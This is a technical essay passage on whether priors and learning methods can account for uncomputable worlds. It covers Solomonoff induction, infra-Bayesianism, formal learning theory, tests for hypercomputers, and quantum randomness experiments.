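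Dai had proposed using set theory directly, which can express nearly everything mathematicians study. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. The comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raise a difficulty with the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about sizes of infinity that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. The suggested answer is that the description counts towards whichever number is correct, even if nobody can find out which.

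This measure excludes a device that decides whether any given sentence of set theory is true. Alfred Tarski proved that such a language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". The language therefore cannot describe the device's behaviour, and the measure gives it no weight. The priors over sentences described earlier have the same limit, since each gives probabilities only to sentences in its own language.

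### The Berry argument

Dai found a general reason for these failures. It resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number not definable in fewer than twelve words", a phrase that seems to define the number in eleven. Let P be any probability distribution over the whole numbers. At most 2^1,000,000 numbers can have a probability of at least 2^(−1,000,000), because the total can't exceed 1. Let x be the smallest number with a probability below that. Suppose that it takes 10,000 bits to write down the definition of P followed by "the smallest number with a probability below 2^(−1,000,000)". A prior that rewards short descriptions should give x a probability of around 2^(−10,000), but P gives it less than 2^(−1,000,000). Whatever P is, it gives almost no probability to some describable number.

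The argument still works if P itself takes a long time to describe, because the length of P's definition is fixed and we can make the threshold as small as we like. If P takes a billion bits to define, a threshold of 2 to the minus a trillion has the same effect.

Another objection is that the phrase doesn't count as a description because nobody can use it to compute x. This is false for a computable P, since a program can calculate one probability after another until it finds x. A computable prior therefore gives far too little weight even to some numbers with short programs. The objection is correct for the Solomonoff prior. Programs can approximate its probabilities only from below, so a number that looks improbable now may have a short program that hasn't finished running, and no program can confirm that x is below the threshold. Dai answered that x still has a short description, and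 that we can't rule out that uncomputable physics would let somebody find x and show it to us.

Demski asked whether the argument needed to assume that only the length of a description matters. Dai replied with a version that doesn't. With smaller numbers than Dai's, it goes as follows. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let xₙ be the smallest number not chosen already for which P(xₙ) is below 4^(−n). Define a rival P′ that gives xₙ a probability of 2^(−n) and everything else zero. These probabilities add up to 1, and

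P′(xₙ) / P(xₙ) > 2ⁿ.

If the observed number is x₁₀₀₀, P loses over 1,000 bits more than P′. This difference has no fixed bound that holds for every n, whereas the Solomonoff prior's extra loss relative to any computable rival is bounded. Defining P′ requires a language at most one level above the one needed for P in Tarski's hierarchy, where each language can define truth for those below it.

The argument rules out a single definable prior that weights every definable possibility in proportion to its simplicity. It doesn't rule out any particular device. We can still give a halting oracle a share of one in a billion, as the person in the earlier example did, or give a share to the second-level oracle as well.

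Demski also saw that a wider prior could add little to forecasting. Anyone who uses one will have to run a computer program that reasons about it, perhaps by proving theorems. Because that program is a computable method, its total lead over the Solomonoff predictor is bounded. Demski still hoped that a wider prior would let a reasoner explicitly recognize a halting oracle when the evidence was good enough.

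### What a real machine gives up

The bound applies to a predictor that nobody can build, because no program can calculate the Solomonoff prior. Defenders of the method usually answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine by saying that all such priors eventually converge, and they answer the objection that it is uncomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't rely on both replies, because the approximations don't share the guarantee of convergence.

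A diagonal argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Each symbol in the sequence is the one to which the distribution gives the lower probability, given the symbols before it. The sequence is computable because the distribution is. Each symbol has a probability of at most one half, so the first n have a joint probability of at most 2^(−n), and the whole sequence has probability zero. Another computable distribution may give that sequence a positive probability and exclude a different one. Two systems that use these distributions may then never come to agree, and one of them may even give a positive probability to their moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence.

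Putnam's sequence works like Dai's hostile sequence but doesn't need a hypercomputer. For any actual predictor, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can generate a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. A real machine therefore excludes some computable worlds too, so assuming that the world is computable doesn't prevent these errors.

Part of the bound still holds in practice. A program that averages 1,000 forecasting methods with equal weights loses at most about 10 bits more than the best of them, on any data, as long as it has time to run them all. It can't have the same guarantee against every computable method.

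### A wager for uncomputable worlds

The exclusion does little harm in the examples so far, because they treat computable and uncomputable worlds as equally important. In *A wager against Solomonoff induction*, Treutlein (2018) argues that uncomputable worlds may matter more. He models a universe as a set of "value locations", where something of value could exist. A computable universe has countably many of these, but an uncomputable one could have uncountably many, so a powerful AI that gave uncomputable universes a probability of zero might ignore an immense amount of value. Treutlein therefore recommends giving them a probability above zero. He also considers acausal trade, in which agents that can't affect each other cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. Agents in countable and uncountable universes might both gain from such trade.

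The wager depends on what is at stake and gives no reason to think that uncomputable worlds are likely. Its conclusion is also rather too strong. If an uncountable set of locations outweighs every countable one, uncomputable worlds will dominate every decision, whether their credence is 1 per cent or one in a trillion. Putting an upper limit on utility avoids this but makes the wager much weaker, since a small enough credence then makes the possible gain negligible. The wager still shows that the designer's assumption is incomplete. A designer who cares about what happens in uncomputable worlds, and not only about forecasting, has to decide how much they matter, and a prior of zero settles this by giving them no weight.

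### When the truth is outside the hypothesis class

Another approach accepts that the true world may be missing from any list of hypotheses and changes the decision rule. In episode 14 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Vanessa Kosoy explains infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a convex set of them, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. The agent calculates the expected value of each action under every distribution in the set and chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest, as if an adversary would pick the distribution.

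This gives a better result against the hostile sequence. Suppose an agent is completely ignorant of the next symbol, so its set contains every probability from 0 to 1. A firm guess of either 0 or 1 has a worst-case success rate of zero. Tossing a fair coin to choose the guess succeeds half the time whatever the symbol is, provided the adversary can't foresee the toss. The agent therefore tosses the coin and expects to be wrong half the time, while the Solomonoff predictor is wrong every time. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people adopt randomised methods because they assume a superior adversary. Here that caution makes the agent less accurate in worlds that have no adversary.

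An agent of this kind can also be ignorant about one part of the world and not another. It could hold that every even-numbered symbol is 0 and make no claim about the odd-numbered ones. That hypothesis can be true even if the odd-numbered symbols are a halting oracle's answers, and the agent can use the hypothesis without representing the oracle.

Economists and decision theorists used such sets, called credal sets, before infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesianism adds an offset, so its basic objects combine a probability part with a constant added to the expected value. The comparison in the title is of worst-case performance, which the decision rule is designed to improve.

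Wyeth and Hutter find that the Solomonoff prior itself can be read as a credal set, because its probabilities sum to less than one when some programs stop printing. The missing probability could be the chance that the sequence ends, which might mean death for an agent, but they know of no strong argument that it matches an agent's chance of dying. They find it equally natural to read it as total ignorance about what comes next. The prior then represents every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the prior does, however the missing probability is assigned.

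How the missing probability is interpreted can change what an agent does. In one example, an action gives a reward of 1 per round forever. Another gives 2 per round, but half of the remaining probability goes missing each round, starting with the first. Rewards in successive rounds are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the first action is worth 1. The second is worth 2/3 if the missing probability represents death, with no further reward. It is also worth 2/3 if the missing probability represents ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, because the lowest possible reward is zero. If the agent instead rescales the probabilities so that none is missing, the second action is worth 2 and looks better than the first.

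Reading the missing probability as ignorance also makes the exclusion of halting oracles less strict. Wyeth and Hutter describe a case in which half of the probability is missing before the first symbol and a fair coin accounts for the rest. The credal set then contains every mixture that puts half its weight on the fair coin and half on any distribution. The second half can go entirely to the list of all halting answers or entirely to some other sequence, so the probability of the halting list ranges from 0 to 1/2. On the betting account, such a system would pay nothing for a ticket on the halting list, but it would not sell one for less than half its payout.

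Evidence doesn't change this kind of ignorance the way it changes a small prior. If we update each distribution in the set separately by Bayes's rule, then after ten answers that match the halting list, the probability of the halting list ranges from 0 to 0.999. The top comes from the distribution that assigned its free half to the halting list, and the bottom from those that assigned it to sequences the answers have now ruled out, which leaves only the coin. More correct answers bring the top closer to 1, but the bottom stays at zero, so a system that assumes the worst would still pay nothing for the ticket.

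## What finite observations can and cannot decide

The evidence for a halting oracle is always a finite list of answers, and the evidence about reading A, the claim that the sequence of all observations is computable, is also finite. No finite record can prove or refute reading A, because every finite record is the start of both computable and uncomputable sequences. The record 0110100, for example, could continue with endless 0s, which would make the whole sequence computable, or with the list of all halting answers, which would make it uncomputable.

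In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, the logician Martin Davis (2006) imagines engineers unveiling the first hypercomputer and guaranteeing that its output is uncomputable. He points out that the audience will only ever see finitely many numbers, and that both infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many uncomputable ones begin with those numbers. The same is true of a record of one person's behaviour. Glymour and Kelly (1990) titled a commentary *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*, after the physicist who argues that human thought is uncomputable.

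### What an endless inquiry could settle

Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. M. Gold in the 1960s, studies what a method can achieve if the observations never stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who believes that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't. Whether or not all ravens are black, she eventually holds the right belief and keeps it, but if she only ever sees black ravens, she can never be certain that her belief is right.

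Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, define several standards of success for testing a hypothesis. A method reads the record after each observation and outputs "yes", "no" or nothing. It verifies a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually gives a final "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true, and refutes it with certainty if it eventually gives a final "no" exactly when the hypothesis is false. The weaker standards let the method change its answer. A hypothesis is verifiable in the limit if some method settles on "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true, though no output marks the point at which it has settled. It is refutable in the limit if some method settles on "no" exactly when the hypothesis is false. A method that does both decides the hypothesis in the limit.

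A hypothesis can be impossible to falsify and still decidable in the limit. Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of black swans refutes the first possibility, because they may all be exceptions. But an observer who changes her view whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far contradict it will eventually settle on the right one.

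Reading A is verifiable in the limit, at least for an ideal learner who has a list of all the computable sequences. The learner takes the first sequence as a candidate and answers "yes" as long as the candidate matches the observations. When the candidate fails, the learner answers "no" once and moves to the next sequence that fits the whole record. Suppose the list begins with endless 0s, endless 1s and 010101…, and the observations alternate, starting with 0. The learner answers "yes" after the first symbol and "no" after the second, adopts the third sequence, and answers "yes" from then on. If the data are computable, the learner eventually reaches a candidate that never fails. Otherwise every candidate eventually fails, and the learner answers "no" infinitely often.

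No method does the reverse, settling on "no" exactly when the data are uncomputable. An opponent who chooses the data and has the list of computable sequences can defeat any such method. The opponent starts with a symbol that differs from the first symbol of the first listed sequence, then supplies 0s until the method outputs something other than "no". The opponent then supplies a symbol that differs from the second listed sequence at that position, returns to 0s until the method again outputs something other than "no", and continues this way through the list. If at some stage the method outputs "no" forever, the data end in endless 0s, so they are computable and the method is wrong. Otherwise the data differ from every computable sequence and so are uncomputable, but the method never settles on "no". Kelly and Schulte use a similar opponent against the simpler hypothesis that a certain symbol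 appears only finitely often.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a person who uses the Solomonoff prior becomes nearly certain, in a world of endless coin tosses, that the sequence is uncomputable. That happens with probability 1, not for every possible sequence. Kelly and Schulte note that every Bayesian reasoner's own prior assigns probability 1 to approaching the truth about hypotheses like reading A. The sequences on which the reasoner fails, including any the opponent would build, have a total probability of zero under that prior.

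Kelly and Schulte let the reader decide whether requiring success on every sequence demands too much or requiring success only with probability 1 demands too little. Suppes (1998), reviewing Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, called it an "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept of scientific method. But under the probabilistic standard, each reasoner's own prior determines which failures count, so meeting the standard can't reassure anyone who doubts the prior.

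### Why a computer does worse

A computer can't follow the ideal learner's method. It can list all programs, but some print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. When a candidate program stalls, the computer can't determine whether it will ever print another symbol.

No other computable method succeeds either. Suppose a program settled on "yes" exactly when the data were computable. Every finite record has uncomputable continuations, so some extension of it makes the program answer something other than "yes". A second program could search for such an extension, add it to the record, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable because the second program produces it, but the first program never settles on "yes".

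*Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) traces the study of such learners to Gold's 1967 model, in which the learner has to settle on a correct rule for the data. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) summarises Gold's negative result that, even if we know a black box follows a computable rule, finding the rule is in general unsolvable. The ideal learner can find it, because the candidate that never fails gives the rule.

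Therefore, only a learner more powerful than a Turing machine can verify reading A in the limit, and nobody can build one if reading C, the physical Church–Turing thesis, is true. A computer can verify in the limit the narrower hypothesis that some program prints the first n observations within n² steps, for every n, because it can reject any candidate that exceeds the time limit.

### Theories with uncomputable predictions

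Kelly and Schulte show that a computer can sometimes test a theory whose predictions no computer can derive. So testing a theory doesn't always require deriving a prediction and comparing it with what happens, although it seems to.

A computer can test the theory that a box correctly answers halting questions 1, 2, 3 and so on by running all the programs in parallel as the answers come in. If a program stops after the box printed "never stops", the theory is false. A wrong "stops" is harder to detect, because a program that is still running may stop later. The computer can track the earliest program that is still running after the box printed "stops" for it. It outputs "no" while that program runs and "yes" once when it stops, then moves on to the next such program. If the box wrongly printed "stops" for any program, the computer eventually outputs "no" forever. This never happens if all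 the box's answers are correct, so the computer refutes the theory in the limit.

Kelly and Schulte prove that if a theory predicts a single sequence of observations, each with finitely many possible outcomes, a computer can verify the theory in the limit only if a computer can derive all the theory's predictions.

The situation changes if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the box has to print the exact step at which each program stops, or "never". If the box prints "step 412", a computer can run the program for 412 steps and check whether it stops at that step. If the box prints "never" for a program that does stop, running the program will eventually reveal the error. So a computer can refute this theory with certainty, although it can't derive the predictions. Kelly and Schulte's own example goes much further, because neither a halting oracle nor any finite tower of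 stronger oracles could supply its predictions.

Exact Bayesian reasoning does worse than the computer's test on such theories. If the box prints "never" for a program that stops after a trillion steps, that answer contradicts the theory. Someone who follows Bayes's rule exactly must lower the theory's probability to zero at once, which requires knowing that the program will stop, whereas the computer's test can wait until it does. Kelly and Schulte prove that, for their own example, a computable method refutes the theory with certainty, while no Bayesian reasoner, even one helped by a finite tower of oracles, approaches the truth on every sequence.

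### Uncomputable constants

Geroch and Hartle (2018), in *Computability and Physical Theories*, a paper they wrote in 1986, ask what would happen if a theory predicted an uncomputable number for the result of a measurement. They call a number measurable if a technician could follow fixed instructions, starting from raw materials, and obtain it to any required precision. Two metal rods cut beforehand to the right ratio don't count. Their example of an uncomputable number is

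K = a₁/3 + a₂/9 + a₃/27 + …,

where aₙ is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it does not.

Suppose we know that programs 1 and 3 stop and program 2 never does. The first three terms add up to 0.370 and the rest can add at most 0.019, so K lies between 0.370 and 0.389. A measurement of 0.41, accurate to 0.01, would refute the theory. A more precise test requires finding out whether program 4 stops, then program 5, and each answer may need a new idea. Geroch and Hartle conclude that such a theory still makes definite predictions and that the lack of a routine method would be "merely an inconvenience".

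This is too optimistic if scientists together can reason no better than some program. Provided they never accept a false proof, there must be a first program that runs forever without their ever proving it, since otherwise they could solve the halting problem. They could never derive the theory's prediction for that program's digit, so if the measurement wrongly gave a 1, they could never prove it wrong. They could only trust the theory and use the measurement to learn the answer. Later digits could still expose an error, for example a measured 0 for a program that people have seen stop.

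Geroch and Hartle thought quantum gravity might produce a theory of this kind. One proposed calculation sums over all four-dimensional shapes and counts each shape once, but no program can decide in general whether two descriptions give the same shape. They warned that a calculation with an uncomputable step can still have a computable result. For example, suppose program n adds 3^(−n) divided by the number of steps it takes to stop, or nothing if it never stops. No computer can decide in general which programs stop, but a program that is still running after many steps can add only a tiny amount, so a computer can calculate the total to any precision.

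Leshem (2018), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, considers a theory that a box or a physical constant supplies, one by one, the bits of a particular uncomputable number. Leshem proves that no computable procedure settles on accepting the theory if it is right and on rejecting it if it is wrong, and concludes that anyone who accepts uncomputable physics must revise Popper's account of how experiments refute theories.

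The theorem already follows from Kelly and Schulte's result about finitely many outcomes, and its conclusion is too strong, because only achieving both kinds of success together is impossible. Suppose a theory says that a constant equals K. A computer can approach K from below by adding 3^(−n) whenever program n stops, so if the true value is smaller than K, it will eventually refute the theory with certainty. If the true value is larger, it can still refute the theory in the limit.

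Leshem also proves a positive result. Suppose we take noisy, independent measurements with an unknown average and want to know whether that average is the number of a program that halts. A computer can estimate the average ever more precisely and, if it appears to be a whole number such as 512, run program 512. It answers "no" until the program halts and "yes" afterwards. It settles on the right answer with probability 1 because this involves only one halting question, whereas the theory about K depends on infinitely many.

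No experiment could refute the bare claim that some physical process is uncomputable, because every finite record has uncomputable continuations. Some defenders of physical hypercomputation count this in their favour. But every finite record also has computable continuations, so no experiment could refute the opposite claim either, and the argument favours neither side. Experiments can refute more specific claims. For example, if a box prints "never stops" for a program that later stops, the box is not a halting oracle.

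### Whether anyone could verify a hypercomputer

An article by Davis cited the logician Dana Scott's argument that even if we were given a hypercomputer, no finite set of measurements could verify that it worked. In February 2004 the mathematician Timothy Chow started a debate about the article on the Foundations of Mathematics email list. Leitsch and colleagues recall that Davis had asked in 1958 how we could rule out extraterrestrial visitors one day bringing such a device, much as in Dai's later story.

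Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, liked Scott's argument but worried that it proved too much, because it also seems to show that nobody can know that an ordinary computer multiplies. We can check only finitely many products, and infinitely many rules, some of them uncomputable, agree on those products but differ elsewhere.

The next day Chow (2004) conceded this to the sceptic and instead divided results by whether a finite experiment can verify them. He argued that people only ever carry out finite computations, so it doesn't matter how someone extends them to infinity. He proposed that verifiable results have a kind of certainty that others can't have. In a later message he contrasted 34 × 27 = 918, which anyone can check, with the consistency of the standard axioms of set theory, which no finite check establishes.

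Ord (2004) saw no reason to accept the proposal. He asked whether Chow would still reject a machine's halting answers if people had used them for 1,000 years, the most powerful ordinary computers had found no errors, and an equally old physical theory explained how the machine worked. Chow replied that he would trust the machine to some extent. But a finite amount of data always fits both a theory on which the machine works and one on which it doesn't, so the choice between them must rest on "silver standards" rather than on experiment.

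Chow's distinction is real, but it is between kinds of questions rather than kinds of machines. If an oracle prints "stops" and the program stops after an hour, that answer is as easy to verify as a product. Ord's example also has a weakness, because the ordinary computers could check only some of the machine's answers. After a thousand years of such checks, the machine could still be right wherever anyone can check it and wrong elsewhere.

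People can sometimes check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. Leitsch and colleagues describe a test for a box that reports that two networks have different structures. A tester secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and has the box identify it. If the structures are really the same, the box can do no better than chance, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds. But tests like this, with a single box, cover only problems that an ordinary computer could solve given enough time. A box that reports whether programs halt also couldn't supply a proof for every correct "never stops" answer in some fixed system that people trusted. If such proofs always existed, an ordinary program could solve the halting problem by running the program in question while searching for a proof that it never stops, and no ordinary program can solve that problem.

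### Asking the box whether set theory is consistent

Chow's first message included a thought experiment. We take the standard axioms of set theory, add an axiom that some enormous infinite number exists, and write a program that searches for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. We then ask the box whether this program stops, and it prints "no". Chow offered three interpretations. The answer might make us more confident that the axioms are consistent. Or, since we already believed this, it might make us more confident in the theory of how the box works. Or we might have learned nothing about either.

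If we allow a mathematical claim to have a probability, Bayes's rule shows when each interpretation is correct. Suppose a reliable box always answers correctly, an unreliable one prints "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the box's reliability is initially independent of the axioms' consistency. When the box prints "no", the probabilities change as follows.

| Box reliable, before | Axioms consistent, before | Box reliable, after | Axioms consistent, after |
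|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 64% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, Chow's first two interpretations are both correct. The second row describes the sceptic in Chow's later message, who thinks the axioms are inconsistent and says the experiment has disproved the physical theory. In the third row, the box is trustworthy enough to change even this sceptic's mind. Chow's third interpretation is correct for someone who was certain from the start that the box was unreliable.

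Chow and Ord therefore disagree about what could justify the figure of 99.9 per cent, which has to be the probability that the box is right about a question nobody can check. A record of checked answers raises that probability only for someone who already thinks that success on those questions is likely to extend to questions nobody can check.

### What a theory adds to a list of correct answers

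A physical theory can give a reason to expect success to carry over. In the earlier example, a person who gave a real oracle a prior of one in a billion needed about thirty well-chosen answers to reach even odds. If a theory implies that the box is an oracle, and other evidence already gives the theory a probability of 90 per cent, then the probability that the box is an oracle is at least 90 per cent before anyone asks it a question. The theory also applies to programs of every length, and it may predict when the box will break down.

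Kurur (2004) objected on the list that we would first have to confirm the theory, and asked how anyone could check a prediction that a constant of nature encodes the answers to all halting questions. Koskensilta (2004) answered that nobody has verified all the predictions of quantum physics either. He imagined a well-confirmed theory that describes a device for testing claims about all whole numbers, such as the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a claim is false, the device prints a counterexample. People could try it on claims they had already settled, then on open conjectures, until it printed a previously unknown counterexample that an ordinary computer could check. Koskensilta thought that worrying about the finite number of tests would then make no more sense than it does for quantum physics.

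He is right that every theory goes beyond its evidence, but the evidence may not support the part of the theory that makes the box an oracle. A theory in which a constant equals K has a rival in which the constant has the same first thirty base-3 digits as K and only 0s after them. The two values differ by less than 10⁻¹⁴. If no experiment is precise enough to detect that difference, the second theory succeeds wherever the first does, yet its constant is computable and encodes the answers to only thirty halting questions. We might still prefer K because it has a simple definition, but that is one of Chow's silver standards.

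Koskensilta similarly cautioned that uncomputability in some remote part of the universe might be only an "ideal element" of the theory, useful in the mathematics but with no observable counterpart. The unusual spacetimes described earlier, in which an hour's wait would reveal whether a program ever stops, may be an example. General relativity is well confirmed and permits these spacetimes, but nobody has made an observation in one. The theory's success elsewhere is evidence for such an oracle only if its equations still hold in these spacetimes and nature contains one.

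## Experiments that look for uncomputable physics

A quantum random number generator is the easiest device to build that might produce an uncomputable sequence. In a simple version, a photon hits a half-silvered mirror, and one of two detectors registers it, giving a 0 or a 1. Standard quantum theory treats each result as random. If that is right and the results never end, the sequence is almost certainly uncomputable, which would make reading A (the claim that the sequence of all observations is computable) false. If a hidden program produces the results, reading A could still be true. Several groups have tested whether bits from quantum generators differ from the output of ordinary software.

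### Algorithmic randomness

A random process can have orderly output, since a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Algorithmic randomness is the standard measure of disorder in the output itself. A string of n bits is c-random if no program shorter than n − c bits prints it. An infinite sequence is algorithmically random if, for some fixed c, every initial segment is c-random, counting only programs that mark their own ends.

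No computable sequence is algorithmically random, because a program that prints the whole sequence can print its first n bits given only n. Specifying n takes on the order of log₂ n bits, far fewer than n when n is large. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is algorithmically random with probability 1.

An uncomputable sequence need not be algorithmically random. In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010) give the example of inserting a 0 between all the bits of an algorithmically random sequence. The result is still uncomputable, because deleting the added 0s recovers the original, but half of its bits are predictable. Equal pattern frequencies do not guarantee randomness either. The Champernowne sequence, 0 1 00 01 10 11 000 and so on, contains every pattern with the same frequency as coin tosses would, but a very short program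 can print it.

### Comparing quantum bits with software

Calude and colleagues collected ten strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) from each of five sources. Two sources were quantum generators, the commercial Quantis and one at a research institute in Vienna. The other three were the random number functions of the programs Maple and Mathematica, and the binary digits of π.

They ran five tests. Tests based on entropy and on prime numbers found no significant differences. A test related to compression mainly separated Quantis from the rest. The clearest differences came from counting short patterns and from treating each string as a walk that steps up for each 1 and down for each 0. The table gives the average scores. The pattern score appears to be the gap between the most common and rarest patterns, and the walk score is the distance between the walk's highest and lowest points.

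| Source | Pattern score | Walk score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantis | 207,200 | 211,300 |
| Vienna | 337,100 | 152,900 |
| Maple | 60,210 | 125,300 |
| Mathematica | 41,870 | 96,450 |
| π | 40,220 | 82,120 |
| Fair coin, in theory | about 50,000 | about 105,000 |

The last row comes from the standard formulas for coin tosses. Compared with it, the software behaved much as a fair coin would, and the quantum devices strayed too far. This suggests that Calude and colleagues were wrong to take the wider walks as a sign of greater randomness. Slight imperfections in the hardware would explain the wider walks, since a device that favours one symbol drifts in one direction. A computable process with the same imperfections would get the same scores.

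The test based on prime numbers has a better rationale. To check whether n is prime, the Solovay–Strassen method picks random numbers between 1 and n − 1 and does a quick calculation with each. If n is composite, at least half of the choices show that it is, and if n is prime, none do. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that numbers taken from a long enough c-random string, with c large enough, always give the right answer. Strings that give a wrong answer are so rare that a program can identify one by its place on a list, which makes it compressible. But the theorem doesn't imply that compressible strings do badly.

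Abbott, Calude and colleagues ran four versions of this test in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018). They used 80 strings of 2²⁶ bits from each of six sources: a quantum device, four software generators and π. Three versions used the 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits, which are composite numbers that pass a simpler primality test. Two of those three versions found no significant differences.

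The third version counted the bits needed from each string to identify all the Carmichael numbers as composite, and the quantum strings did better than most of the others. Abbott and colleagues then swapped every 0 and 1, and the quantum strings did worse by about the same amount. Swapping symbols can't make an uncomputable sequence computable, so they attributed the difference to bias in the device. The fourth version counted how often odd composites below 50 were misclassified as prime. It distinguished the quantum strings from those of three of the software generators, but not after the swap. They found no conclusive evidence of uncomputability.

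*How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues, 2023) reports that an independent repeat, *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (2021), also found no clear quantum advantage. The 2023 paper then claims the first experimental demonstration of such an advantage. Its team ran the fourth test on ten strings of 2³² bits from each of three sources, an improved quantum device and two software generators. The difference had a p-value of 0.0047, just below their threshold of 0.005.

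However, the test made more mistakes with the quantum strings. It wrongly passed the number 9 as prime 536 times on average, compared with 266 and 260 for the software, and the number 15 about 132 times, compared with 60 and 58. We would expect more random strings to produce fewer mistakes, given the theorem that motivates the test.

The test reads about 40 bits in blocks of three, and it makes a mistake on the number 9 only if every complete block is 000 or 111. A source with 57 per cent 0s produces such 40-bit stretches about twice as often as a fair one. The device misread its three quantum states about 5, 12 and 22 per cent of the time, which could shift the balance of 0s and 1s by several percentage points. Agüero Trejo and colleagues do not report a check for bias. Swapping 0s and 1s would not have revealed a bias for this number, because it only turns 000 into 111 and 111 into 000.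 I think bias or correlation between neighbouring bits is a more likely explanation than uncomputability.

### Why software can pass any fixed set of tests

Suppose each of 100 tests rejects one string in a thousand. Then at least 90 per cent of strings pass them all. A program can go through the strings of a given length in order and print the first one that passes every test, so that string has a short description, however random it looks.

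For any computable time limit, a program can also generate an endless sequence on which no betting strategy that runs within the limit can win unlimited money. The program needs only somewhat more time than the strategies do. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) uses a result of this kind.

Abbott and colleagues imagine a box that prints the binary digits of π from the ten-billionth onwards. People who didn't know how it worked would take it for an excellent random source. Bits from a good program are therefore about as likely to pass tests of randomness as bits produced by chance, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is close to 1. Failing the tests usually reveals a fault in the device.

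### What the Kochen–Specker theorem adds

A different argument starts from the physics of the device and requires a quantum system with at least three distinguishable states. In such a system, each direction in space can stand for a yes-or-no measurement, and quantum theory predicts exactly one "yes" for any three perpendicular directions. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that it is impossible to assign answers to all directions in advance and always satisfy this rule, if the answer for each direction doesn't depend on which other two directions are measured with it.

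Agüero Trejo and colleagues use a sharper version. They prepare the system so that one direction is certain to give "yes". Any direction neither parallel nor perpendicular to it then has no answer in advance. This follows if exactly one of any three mutually perpendicular directions gives "yes", answers that exist in advance don't depend on what else people measure, and the prepared direction has an answer in advance.

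The argument for uncomputability also uses the "epr principle", named after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which states that if repeated measurements produce a computable sequence, the answers existed in advance. Since the answers did not exist in advance, the sequence must be uncomputable. In fact, no program can correctly give infinitely many of its bits. *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012) points out that this is stronger than being uncomputable with probability 1.

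The extra strength comes from the EPR principle, which I find hard to accept. Quantum theory gives an endless run of 0s a probability of zero, but the principle makes it impossible. If a fair coin happened to land heads forever, that wouldn't mean its results existed in advance. Someone who thinks quantum results have hidden causes can also reject the premise that a result doesn't depend on what else people measure. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, the result of a measurement can depend on the whole apparatus. Abbott and colleagues accept that the theorem alone predicts no observable difference in finite strings.

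### Bell experiments and faster-than-light messages

Bendersky and colleagues challenge reading A more strongly by showing what people could do if quantum results had a computable explanation.

In a Bell experiment, two people who are far apart each have a box. In every round, each person enters a 0 or a 1, and their box prints a 0 or a 1. The goal is for the outputs to match unless both inputs are 1, in which case they should differ. If each box's output depends only on its own input, the boxes can get at most three of the four input pairs right, because matching on the three pairs that require it forces the outputs to match on the fourth too. With random inputs, such boxes therefore succeed at most 75 per cent of the time. Quantum boxes can succeed about 85 per cent of the time, and experiments have confirmed success rates above 75 per cent.

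A deterministic explanation must therefore let at least one output depend on the distant input. This influence does not necessarily let anyone send a message, because Bob may be unable to tell what his box would have printed if Alice had entered something else. Bendersky and colleagues show that if a program calculates the outputs, Bob can eventually learn to tell, which would allow Alice to send him a message.

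1. Alice and Bob assume a limit on how long the program takes in each round. Bob lists all programs that stay within it.

2. In some rounds, they enter inputs that they agreed beforehand. Bob keeps the first program on his list that fits all the outputs from these rounds.

3. In the other rounds, Alice enters a bit of her message. Bob uses his current program to look for an input that would make his output depend on hers. If he finds one, he enters it and infers her bit.

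If practice rounds and message rounds alternated, Bob's program could be right in the practice rounds and wrong in the message rounds. So Alice and Bob decide which rounds are for practice using a computable sequence that no betting strategy can beat within the time limit. After finitely many rounds Bob has a correct program, although he never knows that it is correct, and he can then receive each bit of the message infinitely often. If the learning takes M rounds of T seconds each, they can stand more than M × T light-seconds apart, and the message arrives before light could.

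At least one premise is therefore false. Either the outputs do not come from a program that works on the two inputs and the round number, or no one can correctly bound the program's running time, or the boxes don't really exceed the 75 per cent limit, or people can send messages faster than light. Most physicists would give up the premise that such a program produces the outputs. Bendersky and colleagues defend the limit on running time by citing a physical bound on computing speed, about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second for a kilogram of matter. That bound may not apply to a hidden mechanism that already connects distant places instantly.

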